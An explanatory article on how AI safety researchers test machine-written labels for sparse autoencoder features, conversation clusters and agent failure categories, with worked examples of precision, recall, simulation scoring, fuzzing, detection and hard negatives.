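# Validating machine-written labels for features, clusters and failure types in AI safety research

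## What machine-written labels are and what they claim

A machine-written label is a short name or description that a language model writes for a category that an algorithm has found. AI safety researchers look for such categories in the internals of language models, in logs of conversations between users and AI assistants, and in transcripts of AI agents at work. Their methods are unsupervised, so nobody tells the algorithm in advance which categories to find. The algorithm produces unnamed groups of items or lists of numbers. A language model, called the labeller, then reads examples from each category and writes a label such as "plural nouns", "formulaic content generation for SEO" or "premature consensus".

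Once a machine has written a label, people mostly work with the label. They search for it, count how often it appears, and report that a model has a feature for deception or that a tenth of users want help with software. They can do all this without knowing whether the label accurately describes the thing it names, which only testing can show.

### Neurons, features and clusters

A language model turns each token (a word or a piece of a word) into long lists of numbers, which pass through a stack of layers. A neuron is a single unit in one of those layers, and its activation is the number it produces for a given token. Early work on automatic labelling focused on neurons. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* that most neurons respond in several quite different contexts. This makes them hard to label, because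 no short label fits all of those contexts.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second, much simpler network that researchers train to find better units. It takes the list of activations *x* at one point in the model and rebuilds it, approximately, as a weighted sum:

x̂ = b + f₁(x)·d₁ + f₂(x)·d₂ + … + f_F(x)·d_F

Here *b* is a constant and each *dᵢ* is a direction the SAE learned. Training rewards the SAE for keeping x̂ close to *x* and penalises it for using many non-zero weights, so only a few weights are above zero for any one token. Each direction in this dictionary is a feature. The weight fᵢ(x) is the feature's activation, and the feature is active, or "fires", when that weight is above zero.

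Most papers on labelling call the learned entries "features". *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) calls them "latents", to distinguish them from the concepts that the model supposedly represents. Training produces an entry whether or not it corresponds to a human concept.

To form clusters, an algorithm converts each conversation or failure report into a list of numbers (an embedding) and groups those whose numbers are close together.

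### Why machines write the labels

Machines write the labels mainly because there are too many features for people to label. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) trained SAEs with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features on Claude 3 Sonnet, Anthropic's mid-sized model at the time. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024), from OpenAI, trained one with 16 million features on GPT-4. Many features in a large SAE never fire, and only about 12 million of Anthropic's 34 million were alive. Spending one minute on each live feature would still take one person about a hundred working years. That SAE covers only one layer, while McDougall and colleagues released SAEs for every layer of five Gemma 3 models.

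EleutherAI, a research group that builds open tools for machine labelling, estimated in July 2024 that its pipeline could interpret 1.5 million features of the small model GPT-2 for $1,300 in calls to the open model Llama 3.1. Earlier methods would have cost about $200,000.

Conversation logs are also hard for people to read. Users sent ChatGPT about 2.5 billion messages a day by mid-2025, according to *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*, a summary from the United Nations University. Privacy is another obstacle, and some conversations would distress human readers.

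Agent transcripts are fewer, but a ready-made list of failures may not fit them. *Fantastic Adaptive Taxonomies and How to Use Them* (2026) argues that the terms used to diagnose an agent system have to come from that system's own records. For example, a general catalogue has no entry for a programming agent that commits to a greedy strategy when the problem needs dynamic programming.

### How a category gets its label

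The usual pipeline has three steps: discover a category, sample examples from it, and have a labeller name what the examples share. For SAE features, Paulo and colleagues ran a language model over 10 million tokens of text and recorded where each feature fired. They then showed the labeller 40 snippets per feature, each 32 tokens long, with the activating tokens marked and their activation strengths listed. One feature fired in snippets such as "want to quickly circle back" and "were forced to retreat". The labeller's answer began "Prepositions and verbs denoting directional movement or change".

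The label depends on which examples the labeller sees. When Paulo and colleagues showed it only the strongest activations, it tended to write a concise label that missed the weaker cases. When they sampled evenly across the range of activation strengths, the label could become too vague to mean much.

A fourth step often follows, in which a model called the scorer uses only the label to predict which new snippets activate the feature. In simulation scoring, it also predicts how strongly they do. Papers often call the label an "explanation" and the labeller an "explainer".

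Labelling clusters of conversations follows the same steps. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes Anthropic's system of the same name. A model first notes the topic of each conversation, a standard algorithm groups the notes by their embeddings, and a model reads samples from each group and writes a title and a summary.

Failure taxonomies, which name and categorise the ways models or agents go wrong, take more steps and more human decisions to build. Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, started from 3,211 failed runs in which several language models debated a problem over multiple rounds. A model condensed each run into a card and wrote three to eight tags for it, with evidence. The researchers chose six broad headings, such as "consensus/decision". The model then proposed narrower labels under each heading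 from a sample of 50 tags, and the researchers removed redundant ones by hand. Tags that fitted no label were clustered, and another model decided whether a cluster needed a new label.

Instructions to the labeller also affect the labels. *The Collaboration Tax* (2026), another study of cooperating agents, had a model describe 700 failures and name the resulting clusters, but forbade words such as "verify", "share" and "communicate" in any name, to force the labeller to be specific. The prompt in *ErrorMap and ErrorAtlas* (2026) limits the number of categories and the length of each name, and requires each name to identify only one skill. A tidy set of short, non-overlapping names may therefore reflect the prompt as much as the failures. Unlike SAE features, these clusters are formed from a model's descriptions of the transcripts, so a mistake in a description carries over into the cluster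 and then into its label.

### Precision and recall

The simplest way to test a label is to treat it as a rule for sorting items. The items that fit the label should be the same ones that belong to the category it describes. Precision is the share of items fitting the label that belong to the category. Recall is the share of items in the category that fit the label.

EleutherAI illustrates the two with a feature that fires on the word "stop", but only after "don't" or "won't". (Gao and colleagues give an earlier version with "don't" and "can't", which they credit to Bills and colleagues.) Suppose a collection of text contains "stop" 1,000 times, including 40 times after "don't" and 20 times after "won't". The feature fires 60 times.

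| Label | Occurrences that fit | Of these, feature fires | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "the word 'stop'" | 1,000 | 60 | 6% | 100% |
| "'stop' after 'don't'" | 40 | 40 | 100% | 67% |
| "'stop' after 'don't' or 'won't'" | 60 | 60 | 100% | 100% |

The first label is too broad and the second too narrow. Predictions of firing based on the first would be wrong 94 times in 100, while those based on the second would always be right but would miss a third of the firings. Real labellers readily write labels that are too broad. Puri, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *FADE*, show a feature for the expression "under someone's belt" whose label was simply "belt". The label looks right beside the examples, but nothing in it would lead a model writing new sentences to use the expression that makes the feature fire.

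Both measures depend on agreement about what fits the label, but ordinary language is sometimes ambiguous. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) count 2000 and 2003 as fitting the label "years between 2000 and 2003". Another tester could exclude them and get different numbers for the same label and neuron.

### Four claims in one label

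So far the label has been a claim about which items belong to the category. Huang and colleagues state a strict version, that a neuron activates on "all and only" the inputs the label picks out. But a reader may take the same words as a claim about how the category affects the model's behaviour, which category it is, or how common something is.

A feature's membership, meaning the inputs that activate it, can differ from its effect on the model's output. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) describes a feature that fires mainly on text about business and financial competition but pushes the model's output towards war. The two are related, as in "trade war" or "bidding war", but a labeller given only the activating text will write something about business. That label could have excellent precision and recall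 and still mislead anyone who turned the feature up. EleutherAI found a feature that had no visible pattern in its inputs, which were mostly function words and punctuation, but that promoted "she", "her" and "herself" as the next word.

For a failure label, the claim about effect is that the labeled problem made the run fail. Pitre and colleagues compared failed debates with 500 successful ones and found reasoning errors in 35% of each. The label "reasoning error" may therefore be accurate for every run it is applied to without explaining why any of them failed. Persistent wrong framing looks like a more promising explanation because it appeared in 60% of failed debates and 8% of successful ones, but this difference doesn't prove that it caused the failures.

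The identity claim is that the label picks out this category and no other. McCann (2026), in *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, examined 722 features labeled by human experts and found the label "plural nouns" on 101 of them, an extreme case of what this literature calls collision. All 101 labels may be accurate, but a reader cannot tell which feature is meant by a sentence such as "the model uses its plural-nouns feature here", and a test showing that "plural nouns" is true of one feature does not rule out the other 100.

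Claims about how common something is appear whenever researchers publish shares. Tamkin and colleagues report that web and mobile app development made up over 10% of a million conversations with Claude. Pitre and colleagues report failures of recovery or correction in 94.9% of failed runs. Such a figure depends on the label in a way that simple algebra makes clear. If a category has M true members, then recall × M of them fit the label, and the total number of items that fit is

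M × recall / precision.

An analyst who counts a category by counting everything that fits its label therefore gets recall/precision times the true number. For the label "the word 'stop'", that is almost 17 times the true number. A correct count doesn't show that the label is accurate. If precision and recall are both 50%, the count is exactly right even though half of the counted items are wrong. An analyst who instead counts the members of a cluster and publishes the total under the cluster's label reports precision/recall times the number of items that fit the label.

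These distinctions matter most for the labels that safety researchers care about most. If a feature fires on text about deception with high precision and recall, that does not show that the feature makes the model deceive, that it is the only feature involved, or that the model deceives often. Templeton and colleagues, who found such features, warned against reading much into their existence, because knowing about lies, being able to lie and actually lying are different. They also treated a feature's match with its concept and its influence on behaviour as claims that need separate evidence.

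### How much evidence each claim needs

Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, treat a feature's label as a hypothesis. They grade the evidence for each kind of claim about a feature separately:

| Claim about a feature | Weak evidence | Moderate evidence | Stronger evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description (the label fits) | Only selected activating examples support the label | The label predicts activation on unseen examples, both positive and negative | The label survives counterexamples and hard negatives (items that resemble members but do not belong), and tells the feature from similar ones |
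| Prediction or diagnosis | A correlation on the training data | Good predictions on held-out data, against a relevant baseline | The predictions generalise and are well calibrated; rivals get the same supervision; checks rule out confounding and data leakage |
| Mechanistic role | The feature is active alongside others, or behaviour changes without adequate controls | A targeted intervention (a change to the feature's activation) has the predicted effect | Tests vary the meaning of the input, control for the SAE's reconstruction error, and examine alternative pathways |
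| Control of a task | A few selected successes | The task improves over a baseline, and the researchers check other abilities | Rival methods get equal treatment, and tests cover robustness, side effects and persistence |

A new label belongs in the first cell of the first row, because only selected examples support it. Scoring it on unseen text can move it one cell to the right. Only the third cell covers identity, which is tested by comparing the feature with similar ones. The table has no row for how common a behaviour is, because it covers features and not their frequency in the world.

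A small example from Lamsiyah and colleagues, built on an argument by Makelov and colleagues, shows why mechanism and control have separate rows. In the example, a model's internal state has three coordinates, and its output is the sum of the second and third. Input A produces the state (2, 0, 1) and input B the state (0, 0, 0), so the outputs are 1 and 0. The first coordinate distinguishes A from B but has no effect on the output. The second could change the output but is zero for both inputs. The third accounts for the entire difference in output.

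Now an experimenter copies A's component along the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 into B. B's state becomes (1, 1, 0) and its output becomes 1, the same as A's. A feature along that direction would pass a membership test, because it separates A from B, and it would also pass an intervention test. But the edit left the third coordinate unchanged and worked through a route that the model does not use without intervention. The feature may still be good for steering the model, but a label that presents it as the cause of the model's normal output is false.

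## Scoring a feature label by how well it predicts activations

To test whether a label holds beyond the examples it was written from, researchers give a scorer only the label and compare the scorer's predictions on other text with the feature's actual activations. Scoring methods differ in what the scorer sees and what it has to predict, and the same label can score well on one method and badly on another.

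### Simulation scoring

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues introduced the oldest of these methods in *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (OpenAI, May 2023). They used GPT-4 to label single neurons in GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, and to score those labels. Others later applied the method to SAE features.

The first step is to generate the label. The researchers ran 50,000 excerpts through GPT-2 XL and showed GPT-4 the 20 that activated the neuron most, according to *Automated Interpretability*, a set of course notes by Atkinson and Feucht (2024). *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) explains that the researchers set negative activations to zero, scaled the rest to a range of 0 to 10 and rounded them. GPT-4 saw the resulting number beside each token.

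To simulate the activations, GPT-4 receives the label and a new excerpt without any activations, and predicts a number from 0 to 10 for every token. Predicting one token at a time is slow and expensive. In the "all-at-once" version, the excerpt goes in once with every activation marked as unknown. At each position, the researcher averages the numbers 0 to 10, weighted by the probability the model assigns to each. If the model puts 70% on 0 and 30% on 10, the simulated activation is 3. This version needs access to probabilities inside the prompt, which, as Paulo and colleagues point out, the providers of the leading closed models do not offer.

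The last step is to correlate the simulated activations *s* with the true activations *a*:

r = Σ(aᵢ − ā)(sᵢ − s̄) / √( Σ(aᵢ − ā)² × Σ(sᵢ − s̄)² )

This is the Pearson correlation, where ā and s̄ are the means. The sums run over the tokens of all test excerpts pooled together, as *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) notes from the released code. A perfect simulation scores 1 and an uninformative one scores about 0. Multiplying all the predictions by a positive constant, or adding a constant to them, leaves r unchanged, so the predictions only need the right relative sizes and don't have to be in the neuron's units.

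### A worked example

Take an excerpt of six tokens:

| Token | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True activation | 0 | 0 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Simulated activation | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 5 | 5 |

The means are 2 and 3⅓. The numerator is 60, and the two sums of squares in the denominator are 56 and 83⅓, so r = 60/√(56 × 83⅓), or about 0.88.

That score is high for a simulation with an obvious mistake. The scorer gave tokens 5 and 6 the same value, although the feature activates on token 6 but not on token 5, so one in three of the predicted activations is false.

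Suppose a narrower label leads the scorer to predict 0, 0, 10, 0, 0, 0. It has no false firings but misses token 6. Its correlation is also 60/√(56 × 83⅓), or 0.88. The correlation therefore doesn't distinguish the broad label, which has a precision of 67% and a recall of 100%, from the narrow one, which has a precision of 100% and a recall of 50%.

There is a simple link between r and these two measures. Suppose activations and predictions are either on or off, and both are rare. The means are then close to zero, the top of the fraction counts the correctly predicted firings, and the sums below it count the real and the predicted firings. This gives

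r ≈ correct / √(real × predicted) = √(precision × recall).

For the feature that fires on "stop" after "don't" or "won't", the label "the word 'stop'" has 6% precision and 100% recall, while the label "'stop' after 'don't'" has 100% precision and 67% recall. Over a large body of ordinary text, simulation scoring would give the broad label about 0.24 and the narrower one about 0.82, so it rightly penalizes the broad label heavily.

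Testing a neuron that rarely fires takes a lot of ordinary text, because a small random sample may contain no firings at all. Bills and colleagues therefore also reported "top-and-random" scores, which are computed on a mix of random excerpts and the excerpts that activate the neuron most. For each neuron, their published data has ten excerpts, about 640 tokens in all, and lists the five strongest first.

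On such a mix, the ranking of the two "stop" labels reverses. Every top excerpt contains "don't stop" or "won't stop", and a handful of random excerpts will probably not contain "stop". "The word 'stop'" then predicts every token correctly and scores 1. The narrower label still misses the "won't" cases and stays at about 0.82 if they make up a third of the firings. EleutherAI describes this effect as a bias towards recall in simulation scoring.

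The mix also lets a simulation get a good part of its score without identifying the right tokens. Chen tested a rule that does not use the label and predicts activity on every token of the five top excerpts and no others. It averaged 0.227 over 400 GPT-2 XL neurons, while GPT-4's published simulations averaged 0.160. GPT-4 cannot have used this rule, because it was not told which excerpts were the top ones. But the comparison shows how much a score can rise just from distinguishing active excerpts from quiet ones.

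### Results for GPT-2 XL

Bills and colleagues labelled and scored all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL. OpenAI reports in its summary of the work that just over 1,000 neurons, about 0.3%, scored at least 0.8. A correlation of 0.8 means that the simulated activations, suitably rescaled, account for 64% of the variance in the real ones. Most of these high-scoring neurons were "not very interesting". The vast majority of the labels scored poorly, and GPT-4 wrote worse labels than humans.

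Atkinson and Feucht reported an average score of only 0.147 in layer 10. Scores were lower in deeper layers and much lower in larger models. Poor labelling may explain the low scores, but so may the fact that many neurons respond to several unrelated things. To get around this, the researchers searched for weighted combinations of neurons that would be easy to explain, which averaged 0.718 in the same layer. SAEs have since replaced this method.

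The researchers checked the correlation against a more expensive test called ablation scoring. They replaced the neuron's activations inside GPT-2 XL with the simulated ones and measured how much the model's predictions of the next token changed. They then did the same with the neuron's mean activation as the replacement:

ablation score = 1 − (change with simulated activations) / (change with mean activation)

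A score of 1 means that replacing the real activations with the simulated ones does not change the output, and 0 means that the simulated activations do no better than a constant. The correlation was a reasonable proxy for this score, and the researchers mostly used it from then on. Huang and colleagues later found that a label can have a high simulation score and still miss the neuron's causal role.

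### Four cheaper scores

For SAE features, predicting the strength of every activation may be more work than the question needs. A feature is silent on almost every token. Paulo and colleagues argue that a predictor could therefore capture most of the variation just by saying when the feature is on, and using its average strength whenever it is. They treat a label as a classifier that sorts excerpts into activating and non-activating, and propose four ways to score it as one. (A fifth, intervention scoring, tests a label against the feature's effect on the model's output.)

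In detection scoring, the scorer sees the label and five excerpts in random order, and answers 1 or 0 for each. Because an answer is a single digit, the test can afford many excerpts, including ones that activate the feature only weakly. A common summary is balanced accuracy:

balanced accuracy = ½ × (share of activating excerpts accepted + share of non-activating excerpts rejected)

Random guessing scores 0.5. A label scores well at detection if it identifies the right kind of text, even if it is wrong about which token matters. Broad labels also score well when the non-activating excerpts are random. For example, the label "the word 'stop'" would get a nearly perfect score, since few random excerpts contain the word.

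Fuzzing uses the same yes-or-no format, but some tokens in each excerpt are marked, and the scorer judges whether every marked token fits the label. In one example from the prompt, the label is about American football positions, and the right answer is yes when "tight end" is marked and no when "about" and "men" are marked. In the version that EleutherAI described in 2024, the wrongly marked items were activating excerpts with the marks moved to random tokens where the feature was inactive. The scorer often failed to detect the wrong marks.

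Fuzzing tests whether a label picks out the right tokens, which detection does not. It is easier than simulation, however, because the scorer is given marked candidates and does not have to find them. It can also miss errors about context, because the marked words will still look correct if the label describes the right sort of word but not the circumstances in which the feature fires.

Surprisal scoring asks the scorer no question at all. A base model, which simply predicts text and has no training in following instructions, reads the label followed by an excerpt. The researcher records how probable the model finds the excerpt, and repeats this with the dummy label "Various unrelated sentences". The value of the label for excerpt *x* is

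V(x) = log p(x | label) − log p(x | dummy label).

A label about banks should make an excerpt about banks less surprising but have little effect on how surprising one about football is. The final score is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen activating excerpt has a higher V than a randomly chosen non-activating one. A useless label scores 0.5. Because V covers the whole excerpt, a label can score well by getting the topic right without identifying the tokens that activate the feature.

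Embedding scoring uses a small model to turn the label and each excerpt into lists of numbers, then ranks the excerpts by how similar their lists are to the label's. The score is again the AUROC. The method favours labels that share a subject with the excerpts and does badly with grammar or sentence structure, which similarity of subject does not capture. Paulo and colleagues used a model with 400 million parameters and got no significant improvement from one with 7 billion.

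They estimated the cost of most of these methods for 100 excerpts per feature:

| Method | What the scorer sees besides the label | What it outputs | Cost per 100,000 features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation, token by token | Plain excerpts | A number for each token | $18,700 |
| Simulation, all at once | Plain excerpts with unknown activations | Probabilities of 0 to 10 for each token | $3,600 |
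| Fuzzing | Excerpts with marked tokens | Yes or no for each excerpt | $676 |
| Detection | Plain excerpts | Yes or no for each excerpt | $588 |
| Surprisal | Plain excerpts, with the label and with a dummy | Probability of the text | No estimate |
| Embedding | Plain excerpts | Similarity to the label | $50 |

The costs for simulation, fuzzing and detection are based on using Llama 3.1 70B as the scorer. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, detection would have cost $5,500 and token-by-token simulation $219,100.

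Prices have since fallen. Chen used Jev, a commercial model that returns probabilities for a fixed list of answers instead of writing text. For the same number of excerpts, detection with Jev costs $58 per 100,000 features, while simulation costs $931 with a two-level scale and $2,222 with a ten-level one. A researcher can run simulation on a whole dictionary at those prices, so cost is a weaker reason to avoid it than it was in 2025.

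### Where the scores disagree

Paulo and colleagues computed all five scores for the same 800 labels and compared how they ranked them. The table gives Spearman correlations, which are Pearson correlations computed on ranks instead of on the values themselves:

| | Simulation | Fuzzing | Detection | Embedding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fuzzing | 0.75 | | | |
| Detection | 0.44 | 0.73 | | |
| Embedding | 0.28 | 0.41 | 0.71 | |
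| Surprisal | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.62 | 0.79 |

Simulation and fuzzing scores correlate because both depend on identifying the right tokens, while embedding and surprisal scores correlate because both depend mostly on the kind of text. Detection falls between the two pairs. The correlation between simulation and surprisal is only 0.15, so a label's rank on one barely predicts its rank on the other.

For example, one feature had a label about verbs that connect a subject to further information, often in formal or descriptive writing. The label scored 0.9 on fuzzing but 0.43 on detection, which is worse than guessing, because it described the right tokens but was far too vague about their context. When "is needed" was marked in the text, the scorer correctly accepted it as a linking verb. Without marks, the scorer could not tell which excerpts activated the feature, since nearly any passage of English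 has a linking verb.

Another label described web addresses with query parameters and scored 0.97 on fuzzing but 0.19 on simulation. For fuzzing, the scorer only needed to know that the marked text was a web address. Simulation required the scorer to say which parts of the address activate the feature, which the label doesn't specify.

Embedding scores can be misleadingly low or high. A label about logical operators and conjunctions scored 0.73 on simulation, where the scorer correctly picked out "plus" in a sentence about installation costs. It scored only 0.43 on embedding, because that sentence doesn't resemble a description of conjunctions. A label about words for direction, movement or progression scored 0.74 on embedding but 0.04 on simulation. Most of the activating excerpts did mention motion, but the simulation scorer picked the wrong words in them.

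A researcher who runs only one test would therefore accept some labels that would fail another. Paulo and colleagues recommend using more than one test where possible. Fuzzing and detection make a sensible pair because they require about the same amount of compute, and a gap between their scores suggests whether the label is wrong about the tokens or the context.

### Predicting activation quantiles

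Yes-or-no tests ignore how strongly a feature activates. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (Dugan, McDougall and colleagues, October 2026) describes a pipeline that takes strength into account, though more coarsely than simulation does. The researchers wanted a detector of AI-written text whose decisions people could check, so they built it from SAE features and kept only those whose labels scored well enough.

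For each feature, the method takes the highest activation in every document and sorts the documents into bins from weakest to strongest, with a separate bin for documents where the feature does not activate. The labeller, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, receives ten documents from across the bins and writes a label of at most 20 words. The same model then acts as the scorer, using the label to predict which bin each of 50 documents came from, based on snippets of their text.

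The snippets extend about 20 tokens on either side of the strongest activation, and the pipeline marks the tokens that activate the feature. In documents where the feature doesn't activate, the pipeline marks a random token. The test is therefore a form of fuzzing with several possible answers instead of two.

The score is the Spearman correlation between the guessed and true bins. Dugan and colleagues call it a simulation score, but it is not comparable with the 2023 simulation score, which uses different predictions and a different correlation. The two correlations can differ even on identical data. In the six-token example, the Pearson correlation is 0.88 for both labels, but the Spearman correlation is 0.82 for the label with the false firing and 0.77 for the one that misses token 6.

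The main version of the detector kept only features that scored above 0.7. For an off-the-shelf set of SAEs applied to academic peer reviews, 22,332 of the 65,153 features with a score above zero passed.

The researchers also have some evidence that the score measures something useful. They had a model rewrite documents to remove only what a label described, then compared the effect on the detector with the effect of switching the feature off directly. If the label is right, the two effects should match. Among 124 features that had passed the threshold, the rank correlation between the effects was 0.78 in the lowest-scoring quarter and 0.87 in the highest. This is the trend we would expect if the score is useful, but it comes from few features and one detector.

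### Choosing what to test on, and with what

A label's score depends on which excerpts the test includes. If the test includes only the strongest activations, a label that fits only those will pass, and labellers that see only the strongest examples tend to write such labels. Paulo and colleagues used 100 activating excerpts for each feature, ten from each tenth of the range of activation strengths, and 100 non-activating ones.

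The corpus also determines which features can get a score. In a sample of 10 million tokens, 15% of one SAE's 131,000 features never fired, and 30% fired no more than 200 times. With a corpus closer to the SAE's training data, only 1% never fired. An average score for an SAE may therefore leave out its rarest features, which could include the ones a safety researcher is looking for.

The number of excerpts affects a score's reliability more than tables of scores usually show. Suppose a label has a true balanced accuracy of 0.75, with equal error rates on activating and non-activating excerpts. With 100 of each, the measured score will be within about 0.06 of the true value in 19 tests out of 20. With ten of each, the margin is about 0.19, so a mediocre label can look excellent.

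Chen compared alternative labels for the same feature on ten excerpts. Scoring each half of the excerpts separately gave a different best label for 25% to 31% of the features, so ten excerpts are too few for choosing between two plausible labels.

Repeating the whole procedure with new excerpts measures the noise more directly. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) did this for SAEs trained on two models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B. It calculated the intraclass correlation, which is the share of the variation in scores that comes from lasting differences between features, and counted values below 0.5 as poor.

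| Method | New excerpts: Pythia | New excerpts: Apertus | Reworded label: Pythia | Reworded label: Apertus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | −0.02 | −0.05 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Detection | 0.18 | 0.07 | 0.82 | 0.93 |
| Fuzzing | 0.35 | 0.16 | 0.24 | 0.27 |

With new excerpts, none of the methods scored individual features reliably. For simulation and detection, the ten best features in one draw of excerpts overlapped with the ten best in another about as much as expected by chance. Each draw also came with new labels, which may explain some of the variation, although they stayed similar in meaning. Rewording a label hardly affected simulation or detection scores but changed fuzzing scores a lot, which is a reason not to rely on fuzzing alone.

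Averages over many features were much steadier. Mean detection scores on Pythia stayed between 0.655 and 0.688 across four very different corpora. So a published average can be sound even when the score for any one feature is mostly noise. Van der Ben and colleagues suggest repeating the scoring with several random draws before reaching conclusions. They want papers to report the corpus, how the researchers chose the examples, the number of draws, the labeller and at least one measure of stability.

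The choice of scorer also affects the result. When Paulo and colleagues gave the same labels to different scorers, the median simulation score was 0.33 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 0.29 with Llama 70B and 0.26 with Llama 8B. Detection scores varied less, at 0.72, 0.74 and 0.70. Chen found a wider gap on one set of labels and excerpts, where the average simulation score was 0.331 with Jev and 0.194 with Llama 3.1 8B. A low score may therefore be due to the scorer rather than the label, and scores from different scorers shouldn't be ranked together.

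Shuffling the labels among the features is an easy way to check that the scorer is using them. In Chen's test, shuffling reduced the average scores to 0.013 for Jev and 0.019 for Llama, so both models' original scores had depended on the labels.

A model that both writes and scores labels, as in the pipelines of Bills and Dugan, could in principle write labels that it can use but that mean little to people. Bills and colleagues looked into this and found that people preferred the higher-scoring labels.

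There is little reason to show the labeller the test excerpts, since it could then simply describe them. *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations* (2023) describes the original simulation method as using unseen excerpts, and *NeuronScope* (2026) defines the score on held-out data.

Even so, the labelling and test examples can overlap by accident. Chen found that delphi, the software that Paulo and colleagues released, picks both with the same random seed. In Chen's run, the labeller had already seen 10 of the 50 test examples for every feature.

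Held-out excerpts from the same corpus can lack the same cases as the excerpts used to write the label. Dugan and colleagues give the example of a feature that fires on "Tom", but only after "Hello". If "Tom" never appears in the corpus without "Hello" before it, the labeller will probably write "the word 'Tom'", and that label will predict activations correctly on every held-out excerpt. They informally checked some of their own labels by having language models turn the labels into search patterns. About half matched their features almost perfectly. The others were too broad to varying degrees, and the scores had not shown this.

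## Checking whether a high score can be trusted

A label can score well because it is accurate, or because the test was too easy to expose its mistakes. In 2023, Huang and colleagues checked which was true of the highest-scoring labels that Bills and colleagues had published for GPT-2 XL. They counted about 1,700 neurons whose labels had a simulation score of at least 0.8, and audited a random sample of 300.

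The researchers built two sets of sentences for each label. To measure precision, they had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fit the label and put each one in a sentence, then checked whether the neuron fired on it. To measure recall, they searched a large body of text for places where the neuron fired and had GPT-3.5 judge whether the label covered them. In a manual check, over 95% of the sentences were valid, and the researchers dropped the wrong or ambiguous ones.

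Mean precision was 0.64 and mean recall was 0.50. The mean F1 score, which combines the two as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), was 0.56. Labels paired with random neurons got an F1 of 0.00, so the real labels carried information, but they were often wrong about simple cases. A neuron labelled "days of the week" fired on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday", and it also fired in a sentence about Philadelphia. Another, labelled "color-related words", did not fire on "magenta".

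Among the 300 labels, F1 had a correlation of −0.1 with the original score, so a label that scored 0.95 was no more likely to be accurate than one that scored 0.8. The score may still be informative over its whole range, because the audit left out every neuron that scored below 0.8, and correlations tend to shrink in such a narrow range. The audit was also strict about recall, since it counted any activation above zero, while the labeller was shown only the excerpts with the strongest activations.

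Huang and colleagues also tried groups of neurons, training a linear rule that made a yes-or-no prediction from the group's activations. Sixteen neurons with labels of similar meaning reached an F1 of 0.73, but sixteen random neurons reached 0.69. With a trained rule and enough neurons, almost any group will seem to represent a concept, so a high F1 for a group is weak evidence that its members' labels are correct.

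### Why random text hides false positives

Huang and colleagues explain the gap between the two scores with the example of a neuron that fires only on "2000" but is labelled "year 2000 and 2001". If the test contains both years equally often, the label has a precision of 0.5.

The five top excerpts behind the original score all contain "2000", and the label predicts them correctly. The mistake shows up only if at least one of the five random excerpts contains "2001". If a share *p* of all excerpts contain it, the probability of that is

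1 − (1 − p)⁵ ≈ 5p.

If one excerpt in a thousand contains "2001", the test has about a 0.5% chance of catching the mistake, and the bad label gets a perfect score the rest of the time. The test would need about 700 random excerpts to have an even chance of catching it.

Looking for the mistake deliberately takes much less work than finding it by chance. This can be done with hard negatives, which here are texts that fit the label but do not activate the feature. For example, if a feature fires on "stop" only after "don't" or "won't", the label "the word 'stop'" can be tested on 50 texts that activate the feature and 50 that do not.

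| The 50 non-activating texts | Texts that fit the label | Of these, feature fires | Precision | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 random texts without "stop" | 50 | 50 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 25 random texts, 25 other uses of "stop" | 75 | 50 | 0.67 | 0.75 |
| 50 other uses of "stop" | 100 | 50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Every row uses the same label and the same feature. The correct label, "'stop' after 'don't' or 'won't'", would score 1.00 in every row, so only the tests with hard negatives can distinguish the two labels.

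The label's precision on ordinary text is 6% in the earlier example, and none of these precision figures measures that. With A activating texts and H hard negatives that all fit the label, precision is A/(A + H), so the tester determines the result by choosing how many hard negatives to include. Hard negatives are useful for finding a mistake and for comparing labels on the same texts. To estimate how often the mistake matters in practice, a tester has to sample texts that fit the label as often as they naturally occur and count how many activate the feature.

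Overly broad labels are likely to become a bigger problem as SAEs grow. Gao and colleagues warn that this failure becomes more serious as features get sparser and more specific. *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations* (Ma and colleagues, 2025) finds hard negatives automatically by picking non-activating sentences that are similar to the activating ones.

Choosing hard negatives takes more thought when the label names a behaviour. A feature labelled "reasoning" may only track words that often appear in reasoning, so it should be tested on text that contains those words but no reasoning. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) concludes that SAEs can favour such correlates in the settings it covers.

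### Which measures notice a wrong label

The formula that turns predictions into a score can also hide mistakes. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) gives an example with six pictures: a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. A neuron fires on the first three, so its correct label is "pet".

| Label | Recall | Precision | Intersection over union |
|---|---|---|---|
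| "dog" | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| "cat" | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| "pet" | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| "animal" | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

For a neuron that activates on pets, intersection over union (IoU) can distinguish the label "pet" from "animal", which has the same recall, and from "dog" or "cat", which have the same precision. IoU divides the number of items that both fit the label and activate the neuron by the number that do either.

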